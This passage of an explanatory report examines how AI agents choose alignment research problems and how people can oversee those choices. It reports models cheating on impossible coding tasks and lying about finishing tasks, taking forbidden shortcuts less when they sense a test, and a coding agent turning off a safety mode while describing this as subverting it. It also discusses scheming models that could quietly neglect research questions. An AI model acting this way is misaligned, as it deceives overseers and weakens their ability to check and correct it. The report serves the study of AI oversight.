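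The same limits apply to the study's test on a more capable model, in which Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the safety gap, while the released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, had closed 72%. This suggests that a weaker model can do useful alignment work on a stronger one. But both figures cover the same ten failures, and the early version had already received some training relevant to alignment.

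The authors say that agents have no score to improve when a failure has no benchmark. A failure might be too new to have one, or so rare in weaker models that nobody thought it worth measuring. It could still become dangerous in a more capable model. They suggest training a model to predict new failures from those seen in earlier generations, and automatically building tests from a few examples of a newly discovered failure. Neither would remove the need to decide which predicted failures deserve attention. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* predicts that errors will escape notice on problems like these, which lack reliable tests.

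### When agents decide what to measure

In *Aligning Autoresearch*, a study from Meta, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had an agent design benchmarks for other research agents. The agent wrote ten tasks, saw how well AI models solved them, read criticism from an AI judge, and revised the tasks over ten rounds to try to make them harder while keeping them valid.

In one run, the agent chose the subject itself. In others, a person described the subject in one sentence, or wrote detailed instructions and selected source material. The table shows four models' scores on the resulting benchmarks, with lower scores meaning a harder benchmark. In the last two rows, the task was to judge whether an author's reply resolves a reviewer's criticism of a paper.

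| Human direction | Muse Spark | Muse Glimmer | Nemotron | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 84 | 80 | 98.0 |
| One sentence | 84.4 | 83.7 | 81 | 83.1 |
| Detailed instructions and sources | 43.5 | 51.2 | 39.1 | 65.9 |

One sentence of direction helped only a little with most of the models, while detailed direction made the benchmark much harder. The effect was smaller for a second benchmark, which tests whether AI systems avoid proposing ideas that earlier research has ruled out. Opus 5 scored 90.7 on the version made with one sentence of direction and 84.4 on the one made with detailed direction.

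These results contrast with Anthropic's, in which detailed human ideas gave no advantage. A likely reason is that Anthropic's agents already had a good measure of success, while Meta's had to create one. But the evidence is limited. Only one run had no human direction, and Li and colleagues supplied the detailed instructions together with selected sources, so it is unclear which helped more. A difficult benchmark may also measure something unimportant, and the model that created the tasks also judged their quality.

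Agents can sometimes devise good measures without help. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, from the research organization Arcadia Impact, describes a run in which agents had to install a hidden behavior in a model so that later training would not remove it. They reached the maximum score almost immediately, then designed harder tests for themselves and used them to find a method that worked. Arcadia Impact considers this by far its most successful run, and much the same thing happened when it repeated the run with one fewer agent.

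The agents in this run had a precise goal, even though their score was no longer useful. Arcadia had less success when it asked agents to gather evidence for a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions are spreading among AI safety researchers. AI judges scored the post. After about 150 submissions, the agents had mostly changed wording and sentence order, and had added little new evidence.

In open-ended work, responding to problems may be harder for AI agents than choosing a reasonable approach. In the two six-day projects described earlier, Kirgis and colleagues found that the agents at first proposed directions close to those of the papers' human authors. The agents did less well when AI reviewers pointed out many of the weaknesses in their work, mostly just adding caveats to their papers.

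*What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) argues that the main bottleneck in alignment research is turning vague concerns into precise questions and deciding which directions matter. Africa wrote in March 2026 that AI could suggest ways to make a concern precise but could not yet judge whether those suggestions captured what people were worried about, and that this was unlikely to change within 18 months. Both Anthropic experiments are compatible with this view, because people had made the concerns precise before the agents began. Arcadia's successful run is a partial exception. Its agents noticed that a test had become too easy and wrote better ones, but people had still decided that the hidden behavior was worth studying.

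## Why a flawed AI-chosen safety agenda could go unnoticed

In the experiments so far, people decided which alignment failures to study, and agents looked for ways to fix them. If agents also chose the failures, a company could collect a lot of accurate research and still know nothing about the most important danger. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Davidsen Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute explain how this could happen even if the agents are not trying to mislead anyone.

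### The argument for undetected errors

Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents researches the safety of the next. People first confirm that the current agents are not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). Those agents then help study their successors. If there is good enough evidence that the successors are safe, the developer deploys them, and they help study the next generation. People hand over more of the work each time.

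This research has to produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model is scheming. To justify deployment, the estimate must be low. It must also be calibrated, so that if a developer rates many models as 1% risks, about 1% of them turn out to be scheming.

The next premise is that such an assessment requires tasks that are hard to supervise. A task can lack clear criteria and still be easy to supervise. Few people could write an exact rule for recognizing a bus in a photograph, but nearly everyone can tell whether an answer is right. People judge research much less reliably. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely accepted that light travels through a substance called the aether, despite a lack of evidence for it.

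Bowkis and colleagues emphasize two of these tasks. One is deciding what a test result implies about alignment, which researchers cannot measure directly. The other is combining many uncertain results that may share the same faults. In a footnote, they add the task of steering a body of research, which requires judging whether each direction is worth pursuing and whether the research as a whole is broad enough. This is problem selection, and they consider it hard to supervise for the same reasons.

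They then argue that errors in these tasks will be harder to find when AI does the research than when people do. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that people notice and leaves the ones they miss. AI agents also make mistakes that reviewers don't expect, such as giving a test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested. The agents produce more work than people can review carefully, and copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Eventually, agents may rely on arguments that people cannot follow.

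In most sciences, later work exposes such errors. Experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905 led physicists to give up the aether, and the delay did little harm. In alignment, an overly optimistic assessment could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents will have to do these tasks well the first time, and that nobody yet has a reliable way to train them for that.

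The premise that AI errors are harder to find has the least direct support. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 lied about finishing a task in 29% of samples. But the testers caught these cases, so the results are evidence that models produce misleading work under pressure, not that reviewers miss it. Nobody has compared how often reviewers miss errors in alignment research done by AI and by humans at similar difficulty.

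### How the choice of problems enters

In the early stages of such a plan, people set the research directions and assemble the safety assessment, but agents still make many small choices, such as which behaviors to look for when searching a model for bad behavior. Later, agents would invent whole lines of research and the measures of success for them, while people acted more like a funding body that evaluates the results of its grants. If an agent devised a faulty measure, every study that used it to judge progress would have the same fault.

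Someone also has to decide when there is enough evidence. To avoid having to combine hundreds of papers, a developer could ask an agent to pick the few that matter most. Bowkis and colleagues point out that the developer would then have to trust the agent's choice.

The number of studies can be misleading. Suppose a developer runs ten studies of a model, each with a 10% chance of missing a real danger. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion.

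Now suppose that half of each study's error comes from one flaw they all share, such as a mistaken theory of how language models behave. Let c be the probability of the shared flaw, and q the probability that a study without that flaw misses the danger for some other reason. The probability that all n studies miss it is

c + (1 − c) × qⁿ

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a shared error makes every study wrong, and each study has a total error rate of 10%. Each study must then be wrong about 5.3% of the time when the shared error is absent. Adding a second study reduces the chance that every study is wrong from 10% to 5.3%, but a thousand more could not bring it below 5%. Ten studies would all be wrong about 5% of the time, which is 500 million times as often as ten independent studies with the same error rate.

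The shared flaw has a large effect on a safety assessment. Suppose the developer initially puts the chance that the model is dangerous at 20%, and the studies never raise false alarms. If the studies' errors were independent, ten reassuring results would lower that chance to about one in 40 billion. With the shared flaw, they lower it only to about 1.2%, or one in 80. A developer that wrongly assumed independence would be extremely confident in a model that might well be too risky to deploy.

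A gap in the agenda can do even more damage than a shared flaw. Suppose all ten studies are perfect, but they cover dangers that account for only 16 of the original 20 percentage points of risk, because no one chose to study the danger behind the other four. After ten reassuring results, the remaining risk is 4/84, or about 4.8%, which is four times the risk left by the shared flaw. More studies of the same dangers would not reduce it.

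These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how strongly the errors of real alignment studies are related. Human researchers also share assumptions, sometimes for decades, but AI agents probably share more, since Chen and colleagues found that even models from different developers propose similar ideas. These shared assumptions may also be hard to spot in advance. If many studies assume that a model lacks some ability and the next model acquires it, those studies could all become unreliable at once.

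### How much of alignment research people can judge

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more optimistic, though cautious. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, he separates empirical alignment research, which people can test by experiment, from conceptual research, which they can evaluate mainly by thinking and arguing about it. The distinction depends on how people check the work, not on how much thought it takes to produce. Physicists could test relativity's predictions, so Carlsmith would not call it conceptual research, even though it was a conceptual advance.

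One of Carlsmith's empirical examples is the finding that a model trained to write insecure code also becomes misaligned in other ways. Other researchers can repeat the training, propose explanations and test what those explanations predict. Carlsmith thinks alignment researchers even have some advantages over neuroscientists, since they can examine and alter a model's internals and run experiments at the speed of a computer. Scientists have a fairly good record of judging such work, so he expects people to be able to automate it with reasonable confidence.

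People have a much weaker record of evaluating conceptual research than empirical research, as persistent disagreement in philosophy and politics suggests. Carlsmith proposes automating empirical research first and using it to improve the evaluation of conceptual research. Researchers could test whether a method of checking arguments leads non-experts to answers that experts already know. They could also study whether models trained on easy problems behave as intended on harder ones, then use the results to predict how models will behave on problems that people cannot check.

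This approach is promising, but it helps less with choosing an agenda. Carlsmith classifies identifying threats, setting strategy and writing safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe to use) as conceptual work, which he says also helps researchers decide which empirical projects to prioritize. By his classification, people would be relying on a weak form of evaluation for the decisions that determine which experiments happen. Experiments can show researchers that an answer is wrong, but rarely that they should have asked a different question.

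Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, argues in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that the problem increasingly looks solvable. His main evidence comes from automated audits like Petri's. By this measure, Anthropic's models improved considerably between May and November 2025, and fairly simple changes in training had large effects. Leike calls the measure very imperfect but the best available.

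Leike also concedes that his team made little progress in 2025 on hard tasks without clear criteria, despite considerable effort. He does not think this rules out automated alignment research, because researchers have found ways to measure progress in several parts of the field. If models have poor research taste, he suggests, people could train them on examples of good taste, or let them try many things, keep the most interesting findings and have the models replicate those repeatedly. He adds that decisions based on taste take up a very small fraction of his team's research time.

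However, a quick decision can still be important, since choosing a project can commit a team to months of work. Anthropic's experiments with automated alignment researchers suggest that trying many things protects against some bad choices. But someone still has to recognize which findings matter, and repeating an experiment mainly guards against chance. In the example above, the ten studies would fail together no matter how often the developer repeated them.

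John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, doubts that people can delegate work they do not understand. In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), he compares them to a client in a comedy sketch who asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some of them in green ink. Such a client does not know what to ask for and may be satisfied with a bad answer. Fixing mistakes as they appear does not help, because the client does not notice them. Wentworth advises people to learn more about the hard parts of alignment themselves, since even partial understanding makes them better clients.

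One objection, from a later review of the essay, is that checking an idea is usually easier than coming up with it, so a cautious developer could still benefit from an AI expert. This is fair when the AI system proposes a solution, but much weaker when people need to check whether an agenda has left something out, because they have to come up with the missing idea themselves.

In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), Wentworth describes the outcome that worries him most. A developer asks an early, roughly human-level AI system how to align a much more powerful one. The system produces what he calls "slop", research that looks fine at first glance but does not solve the problem. The developer cannot safely test the answer on the more powerful system, but believes it and goes ahead. In a variant closer to problem selection, the AI system tells the alignment team that the team's favorite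 ideas will work. The team would then have an agenda that suited its existing beliefs and a growing number of arguments for it.

Leike, Wentworth and Carlsmith all accept that some alignment research is hard to judge, and they disagree mainly about how much depends on that research. Leike thinks a developer only needs a model that is as good as people at alignment research and more trustworthy, and that people can understand such a model's work because alignment research is their own field. Wentworth thinks people understand too little about aligning a much more capable system to recognize a real solution. Carlsmith expects that aligning such a system will require untestable conceptual work, but he hopes people can build a good automated researcher without much of it.

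They also disagree about whether success on checkable tasks is good evidence about tasks that can't be checked. Carlsmith thinks experiments can teach researchers a lot about how models' behavior carries over to new tasks. Bowkis and colleagues reply, in effect, that researchers can't measure this directly on tasks they can't evaluate. For example, a model that learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests may learn only what those tests measure.

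The optimists have the better evidence on well-defined problems that people have chosen. But agents' progress on these problems is little evidence of whether an agent would notice a danger that nobody had written a test for, and here Wentworth's comparison with the ignorant client is hard to rebut.

### If a model neglected a question on purpose

Bowkis and colleagues leave out deliberate sabotage because their argument holds without it. A scheming model would add to the problem, since it could neglect some questions, or argue against studying them, without producing any false results.

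Suppose the agents behind the forty refusal studies in the earlier example had deliberately avoided the question of unobserved behavior. The code, data and conclusions could be the same, and the agents could give the reasonable excuse that the company had no good test for such behavior. Every agenda omits far more questions than it includes, so an omission alone is weak evidence of motive.

Carlsmith compares the problem to reviewing an employee's work. A review that catches honest mistakes or efforts to impress the boss may not catch sabotage by an employee who wants the company to fail. Scientists have rarely had to judge research that might be sabotaged, so their good record of judging work in physics or biology is less reassuring if the researcher might be scheming. A scheming model might also do excellent capability research but poor alignment research, so its capability record would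 be a bad guide to the quality of its alignment work.

Carlsmith warns that a scheming model could withhold good research, even from people who can reliably tell good work from bad. Reviewers cannot assess a proposal that the model never made. He is more hopeful about getting useful empirical work from a model that might be scheming than about getting useful conceptual work, because people can check empirical work more thoroughly. Choosing an agenda is mostly conceptual work, so it is harder to check.

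Models may not behave this way. In Carlsmith's account, scheming requires a model that understands its situation, makes plans and has long-term goals of its own. A model could do a lot of useful alignment research without having all three, particularly if people give it limited tasks with short-term aims. This is less reassuring for a system that runs a research agenda for months, because that job requires long-term planning and some knowledge of who will use the results.

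There appears to be no public evidence that a model has deliberately steered a research agenda. Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that the models of early 2025 were actively scheming. According to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute's December 2025 report found that models can sometimes underperform strategically when prompted to, but found no evidence yet that they attempt this spontaneously. Trehan and Chopra found that models do have persistent preferences among research directions, but such preferences don't show that a model is hiding a plan.

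The lack of evidence for deliberate neglect should be only mildly reassuring, since checks on research outputs would probably not reveal it. But the lack of evidence doesn't suggest scheming either, and someone who treated every neglected question as suspicious would be wrong most of the time. Researchers disagree about how much attention scheming deserves. Wentworth thinks scheming by early systems accounts for a small part of the total risk and that plausible but useless research accounts for much more. Buck Shlegeris, who works on safety measures for untrustworthy models, replied that preventing such systems from escaping or massively sabotaging research deserves a substantial share of safety work. Wentworth later said that neither had argued the underlying disagreement in detail.

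### Why good behavior in tests settles less than it seems

A developer could try to rule out deliberate neglect by asking its research agents to choose among several safety projects and checking whether they pass over an important one. The result would be useful only if the agents chose the same way during real work, but many models now detect when they are being tested and might choose differently then.

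A model's awareness that it is being tested can bias the result in either direction. Some models behave well because they recognize a test, but *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that a model may also behave badly because it realizes that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. A developer who knows only that a model recognized the test therefore cannot tell whether to adjust the safety score up or down.

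Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied made the safe choice less often in OpenAI's safety tests than in similar situations during real use. This is evidence of bias in the less expected direction. In the tests, an agent working on a long task came across something like a warning, a restriction or an obstacle.

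The models' beliefs about the purpose of the test seemed to matter more than knowing it was a test. When Hsu and Arnesen told a model only that it was being evaluated, its success rate did not change significantly. When they described what the test measured, the rate changed substantially, in one direction if the description was correct and in the other if it was incorrect. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often stated the wrong purpose for the test. For example, a model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might ignore a warning that it would respect in real work.

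The six models were safer in use than their scores suggested. These results are also a reason to trust the tests less, because a score that depends on the model's guess about the test could change when the next model guesses differently.

A small experiment on Anthropic's newest public model found the opposite bias. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a researcher writing as peralice used a task that tends to elicit a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

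This seems to conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's finding that merely announcing a test made no significant difference. But peralice's line also described what the benchmark measured, so the two results may be consistent. The experiment took only a couple of days and tested one added line in one environment, and peralice calls the findings very tentative, but a fall from 34% to 7% is large. If Fable 5.2 can infer the same information without being told, a low rate of cheating in a test would be weak evidence of how often it cheats elsewhere.

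Models' awareness of being tested has already affected formal assessments. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own tests unreliable. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the level of US models within a few months.

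Training a model to stop mentioning tests would not necessarily make its scores more accurate, because a model can distinguish tests from real use without writing about it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that every model it examined made this distinction somewhere in its internal processing. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) adds that different ideas about a test affect behavior differently, and recommends that testers report which ideas a model expresses instead of trying to reduce the total number of mentions.

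A model's awareness of being tested does not always distort the results much. Leike reports that Anthropic found and removed a set of training data that had made Claude Opus 4.5 much more aware of being tested. The final model was less aware and less misaligned, and he concluded that the awareness mattered fairly little compared with the real improvement in behavior. This is useful evidence about Opus 4.5, but it predates Fable 5.2, whose behavior apparently depends more on the information it has about a test. Developers can also look beyond fixed tests. *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes how OpenAI combines them with monitoring of training and real use and with audits that try to provoke bad behavior.

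People often behave better when they are observed, and a model that does the same is not necessarily scheming. But good behavior in a test cannot by itself show how a research agent will choose problems once its choices have real consequences. A single test also covers only one or a few choices, while a neglected danger might become apparent only across hundreds. None of these experiments asked models to choose research problems, so no one knows how much a model's choices would change if it suspected it was being tested.

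## How people can oversee the choice of problems

An agent's behavior in tests doesn't reliably predict which problems it will choose in real work, so people also need to examine its real choices. They can check each proposal before work begins and review the whole agenda periodically. Researchers have tested some of the checks on proposals. There is much less evidence for agenda reviews, but they are the only way to find what all the proposals leave out.

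### Checking a proposal before work begins

The simplest check is a record of every candidate question, with the reason for each rejection. In Fujimura's system, a person reading such a record could have spotted the abandoned question about bird calls and asked the developers for the missing model. An agent can write this record with little extra computation, but reading it takes time. At ten minutes each, the 77 candidates from Fujimura's five runs would take about 13 hours, and the Stanford agent's 4,000 short ideas on a single topic would take about 667 hours. Software can make the record easier to read. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (2026), for example, describes a visual tool for inspecting a whole body of AI-generated research. But an agent may not give its real reason for a rejection, and no record includes questions the agent never considered. Nobody appears to have tested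 whether people choose better questions when they have such a record.

People can also write down, before they see any candidate questions, the criteria a question must meet and the result that would end the project. This makes it easier to notice when an agent changes the goal to suit what it can finish, as happened in the six-day project on detecting unfamiliar data. Setting criteria in advance removes some flexibility, though a supervisor can still change them and record why. Somebody also has to apply them, since Fujimura's agent once ignored a rule it had written itself. The wording needs testing because, in experiments by Ho and colleagues, strict instructions made models reject most of the sound proposals. A laboratory could first try its criteria on old proposals whose outcomes it knows.

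A critic model from a different developer may catch faults that the proposing model misses in its own work, and it is inexpensive to run. In Fujimura's system, the critic came from the same model family as the agent and never changed the chosen question. Nobody has tested whether an outside critic would have done better there. An outside critic would be only partly independent, since models from different developers often propose similar ideas.

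AI critics can also be inconsistent. *Ideation Arena* (2026) had 11 AI judges compare pairs of research ideas, then repeated 500 comparisons per judge with the order swapped. Ten of the judges gave consistent verdicts on overall quality 70.6% to 92.5% of the time, and GPT-4o did so only 45% of the time. A laboratory can run every comparison in both orders and send the inconsistent ones to people. This doubles the number of AI judgments, and with the least consistent of the ten judges, people would have to settle about 147 of the 500 comparisons.

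Even a consistent AI judge may not share its users' preferences. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) compared how AI judges and human reviewers ranked proposals for each of 20 research questions. The AI judges agreed with the human panel's average ranking less than individual reviewers did. Some AI judges gave scores close to the panel's average but ordered the proposals differently, so a laboratory that checks only whether the scores look reasonable could miss the problem. However, if each reviewer's own ranking counted toward the panel's average, the comparison would somewhat favor the human reviewers.

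In paired discussion, two people rate a proposal separately and then discuss their differences, which can expose misreadings. Baig and colleagues found that this did not increase overall agreement but helped identify the clearest cases. They did not test whether it leads to better research. Paired discussion takes a lot of expert time, so it is best kept for expensive projects.

### Screening for dangerous topics

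A scientifically excellent question can still be too dangerous to pursue. *Risks of AI scientists* (Tang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) classifies the dangers by the user's intent, the scientific field, and what the research could harm. A malicious user might divide a harmful project into parts that look innocent. An agent with a harmless goal might also use hazardous methods to reach it. Someone therefore has to screen the questions and plans the agent produces, as well as the user's request.

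Tang and colleagues propose committees similar to the boards that approve research on human subjects. In their earlier preprint, *Prioritizing Safeguarding Over Autonomy* (2024), researchers would have listed the objectives and risks of their own work. In the 2025 version, specialists in AI safety would do the assessment instead. That change seems better suited to AI-chosen questions, because a researcher who has only named an area may not know what the agent will propose. The group also suggests that agents get approval from human experts before using critical tools, and it acknowledges that more thorough checks slow research down. It has not shown that its proposed framework prevents harm.

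Automated screens are faster. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeScientist*, describe a research agent that labels each request as pass, warning (risky but still worth exploring) or reject. They built a set of 240 risky tasks in six fields, including requests with concealed harmful intent and harmless requests that could go wrong by accident. Their full system scored about 35% better on safety than earlier research agents, but this gain also reflects other safeguards, such as monitoring of the agent's tools, and a language model did the scoring. Google also screens the research goals that scientists enter into its AI co-scientist. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, tested the system on 1,200 dangerous goals and about 2,000 safe ones. The system passed every check, though they call the analysis preliminary.

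Developers need to test the complete agent. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, 2026) found that a model's refusals do not reliably carry over once it is built into a science agent. *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark of scientific misuse in 12 disciplines, also found harmfulness scores over 32% higher for agents that can carry out extended research.

Screening also produces false alarms. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 candidate questions are dangerous, and that a screen catches all ten but wrongly flags 2% of the others. People would have to review about 210 questions, about 200 of them safe. These errors could especially hurt alignment research, because it often involves studying attacks. A poorly designed screen might reject the proposal, described earlier, to test whether an AI system can evade its monitor by observing delays. A "warning" group helps because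 proposals placed in it go to a person instead of being cancelled.

### Checking the whole agenda

To oversee the agenda as a whole, supervisors can begin by stating the research area explicitly. Fujimura observes that leaving the question to an AI system makes the human choice of area "small, explicit and testable". A supervisor could give the agent several wordings of the area and compare the questions it proposes before paying for any experiments. Publishing the area also lets outsiders suggest what it omits. In *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, part of its published research agenda, UK AISI asks for ways to assess AI systems on tasks that are hard for humans to evaluate because expertise, money or time is limited. However, an area that is too narrow excludes good questions, and one that is too broad gives the agent little direction.

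Supervisors can also reserve a fixed share of effort for important problems that are hard to score. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) calls the preference for measurable problems the McNamara fallacy, the mistake of judging only by what one can count. For instance, people who tell an AI system to find materials that conduct ions well have put conductivity ahead of whether the material is easy to manufacture or recycle, and the system follows that priority.

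Reserved effort could easily go to vague work that never ends. To prevent this, supervisors could require each project to produce something they can examine, such as a new test or a clear explanation of why existing tests fail. They would have to accept slower visible progress, and there is no evidence on how large the reserve should be.

Supervisors could easily track the agenda's diversity by calculating each month the normalized entropy of the agents' effort, or how far that effort departs from the planned division. This would have given early warning of the narrowing in Anthropic's April experiment. But low diversity is only a reason to look more closely, since convergence did not obviously harm the agents' scores in August. Rewarding agents for high measured diversity would be a mistake, because they could raise the measure by giving similar projects different labels.

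People can choose some of the research questions themselves. Anthropic's agents did about as well with human directions as without them, so the main reason to do this is to broaden the research agenda, as assigned topics did in the study by Zhong and colleagues.

A lottery among the proposals that pass the other checks would give a chance to questions that both people and models underrate. Some funders already use lotteries to choose between human proposals. The Swiss National Science Foundation, for example, can draw lots when its reviewers cannot separate applications of similar quality. A lottery gives any particular question only weak protection, and it does not help questions that nobody has proposed. If a laboratory draws two of 40 eligible questions every quarter, each question has a 34% chance of being drawn at least once in two years.

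Finally, supervisors can set dates in advance for redirecting or stopping each line of research. This might have helped with the agents that kept varying an old success or settled too early on one method. But deadlines can also end slow work that was about to succeed, so it seems better to have a person decide at each date whether the work should continue than to cancel projects automatically.

### An illustrative quarterly review

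The following example uses invented numbers. A company asks agents to study how its next model might misbehave while working unsupervised. In three months the agents write 400 candidate questions and pursue 24 of them. Three researchers then review the quarter's work. The table shows how the company planned to divide the computing budget, how the agents used it, and what the reviewers decide.

| Line of research | Planned share | Actual share | Next quarter |
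|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing dangerous requests | 30% | 55% | 25% |
| Obeying instructions hidden in documents | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Agreeing with users' false beliefs | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Behaving differently when unobserved (reserved) | 25% | 8% | 30% |
| A question drawn by lot | 10% | 2% | 10% |

A quarter of the budget has moved away from the plan, and the normalized entropy has fallen from 0.96 to 0.76. Before opening the agents' list, each of the three reviewers spends an hour writing down five questions the company should study. The agents had considered 11 of the 15. One of the other four is whether the model behaves differently when its supervisor is another AI system, and the reviewers add it to the agenda.

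They then spent half an hour on each of the 24 questions that the agents pursued and ten minutes on each of a random sample of 40 from the 376 that the agents rejected. If 19 of the rejected questions deserved to be pursued, the sample would include at least one of them 89% of the time. If only two did, it would include at least one 20% of the time. Sampling is therefore a good way to find a general bias in the agents' choices, but it would probably miss a single excellent question.

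In this case, the sample includes several questions about unobserved behavior. The agents rejected all of them because no benchmark existed, but the company had reserved effort for this subject precisely because it lacked a benchmark. Meanwhile, the refusal score has risen from 91% to 96%, but it has barely improved in the last six weeks.

The reviewers cut the work on refusals and give the agents two months to build a test for unobserved behavior. By then, people outside the project must be able to use the test to tell an ordinary model from one deliberately trained to misbehave when it thinks nobody is watching. If they cannot, the work stops and the money goes to a different approach to the same problem. The lottery question received little effort because its first experiment failed to run, so the reviewers extend it once.

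With a two-hour meeting, the review takes about 28 hours of the researchers' time. If the agents pursued ten times as many questions, reading all of them would take 120 hours instead of 12. A sample of 40 rejected questions would be nearly as useful for detecting a general bias, however long the full list became.

### Helping people guide research agents

*Human-Guided Agentic Research*, an agenda posted online, proposes studying how people can understand and direct large groups of research agents. It distinguishes research with a known goal from research that follows a promising direction. In the second kind, a supervisor needs to know which paths the agents explored, which they left unexplored and why, and whether the work still fits its original purpose. An early mistake can invalidate everything that agents later build on it. The agenda calls for better records, interfaces and working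 methods, and for user studies to test which of them help.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, once told the author that it had found a way to subvert a safety mode. The author later searched the long transcript and found that it had simply turned the mode off. The author also tends to accept one of the next directions an agent suggests instead of typing a new one. This habit shows how a person can approve every decision and still leave most of the choosing to the agent. The author thinks that moving the "Do something different" box from the bottom of the list to the top might help, and researchers could easily test this change.

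Commenters disagreed about the agenda. One thought it focused too much on the faults of current models, since tools built around those faults soon become obsolete. This commenter also saw no need for special supervision if agents acquire good taste and are faithful to their users, and said that leaving the original goal can be the whole point of research. The author replied that the aim is to find principles of good supervision that outlast particular tools, but conceded that the argument is weaker for an agent as capable and aligned as a person. This concession seems right, but people would first need evidence that an agent had reached that level, and examining its choices would help provide it.

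Another commenter, who uses agents to study the internals of models, has to send the agents back to the project's documentation about a quarter of the time because they revert to standard techniques. A third compared the supervisor to the editor of a leading journal, who cannot read every experiment closely and relies on signals about where to look, and warned against treating every deviation as a fault, because new theories often begin with anomalies.

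*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik et al., 2026) suggests a simpler division of work. AI systems would continuously compare hypotheses with new results and keep a record linking each result to its hypothesis, while scientists would choose which experiments to pursue. This is practical in biomedicine, where experiments are slow and expensive enough for people to consider each one. In machine learning, where agents can run hundreds of experiments in a day, people would have to choose among lines of research instead. The AI system would also influence the choice, since scientists may never consider a hypothesis that its summary of the record leaves out.

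Other AI systems can help people review proposals. In debate, one system argues for a proposal, another argues against it, and a person or a third system decides between them. Gottweis and colleagues found that a debate prompt significantly improved how their system ranked hypotheses and made the ranking less sensitive to the order in which they were presented. Those hypotheses all addressed a goal that a scientist had already set. To apply debate to problem selection, a developer could have the second system argue that a neglected question deserves the money more. This might reveal some neglected questions, but not those that both systems overlook.

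Laboratories also need to know how well their reviewers perform. One suggestion is a blinded test in which alignment researchers review AI-generated studies with deliberately added flaws. If they missed fairly simple flaws, they couldn't be expected to find subtle ones. A similar test could measure oversight of a research agenda. An organizer would remove an important question from the plan and see whether reviewers noticed. The result would depend heavily on which question was removed, and no such test of an agenda appears to exist.

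### Problems with human reviewers

All these methods require people's time, which is already scarce. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) says the biggest question for science funders is how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas, and warns that peer review needs help to cope. Automated filters save time, but they also determine which proposals people see. People can check a filter quickly by reviewing a random sample of the proposals it rejected, as in the example above.

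Reviewers may also approve proposals by default. *Atria Dawn* (2026) describes AI development in which researchers kept their authority, but each decision came to depend on more agent work than one person could inspect closely. It warns that people could become reviewers who can only say "yes", making their involvement a placebo. *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight* likewise argues that the hard question is how scientists can stay meaningfully engaged, since their presence alone is not enough.

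Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, try to give others a way to check that humans are in control. They point out that when an AI system has ranked a question first, nobody can observe whether a person really chose it. They therefore want each question to have a named researcher who answers for it, endorses it for reasons they can state, and has real authority to reject it. This is better than a signature because colleagues can ask the researcher to defend the choice without AI help. But a determined researcher could still learn to repeat the AI system's reasons.

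Approval rates provide another check on reviewers. If one in ten proposals were bad, a random set of 50 would have about a 0.5% chance of containing no bad ones. A reviewer who approved all 50 would therefore almost certainly have missed something, unless an earlier filter had removed most of the bad ones. A laboratory could also add a few proposals with known faults and measure how many its reviewers catch. It helps if reviewers write down their own priorities before they see the agent's. Heidari and Mohseni recommend a similar order for interpreting results, citing research on how AI suggestions bias doctors who read mammograms.

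More human control will not always improve a research agenda, because people also have biases and follow fashions. Even experienced safety researchers often disagree about which proposals are better, and the hope of publication influences what scientists study. A supervisor who rejects whatever looks strange could remove the questions that an AI system was useful for finding. Heidari and Mohseni acknowledge that human judgment can be slow, biased or captured by narrow interests, and suggest that people override AI proposals openly so that others can contest the decision. A laboratory could also pursue a few rejected proposals to find out how often its reviewers were wrong.

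### Who should have the authority to choose?

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *The Republic of Science* (1962) that scientists should choose their own problems. He thought they coordinate well without central direction because each adjusts to what the others have found, like people assembling a jigsaw puzzle in sight of one another. This argument depends on many people with different knowledge judging for themselves, so it would be much weaker if most of them asked the same few AI models what to study, even if each was formally free to refuse.

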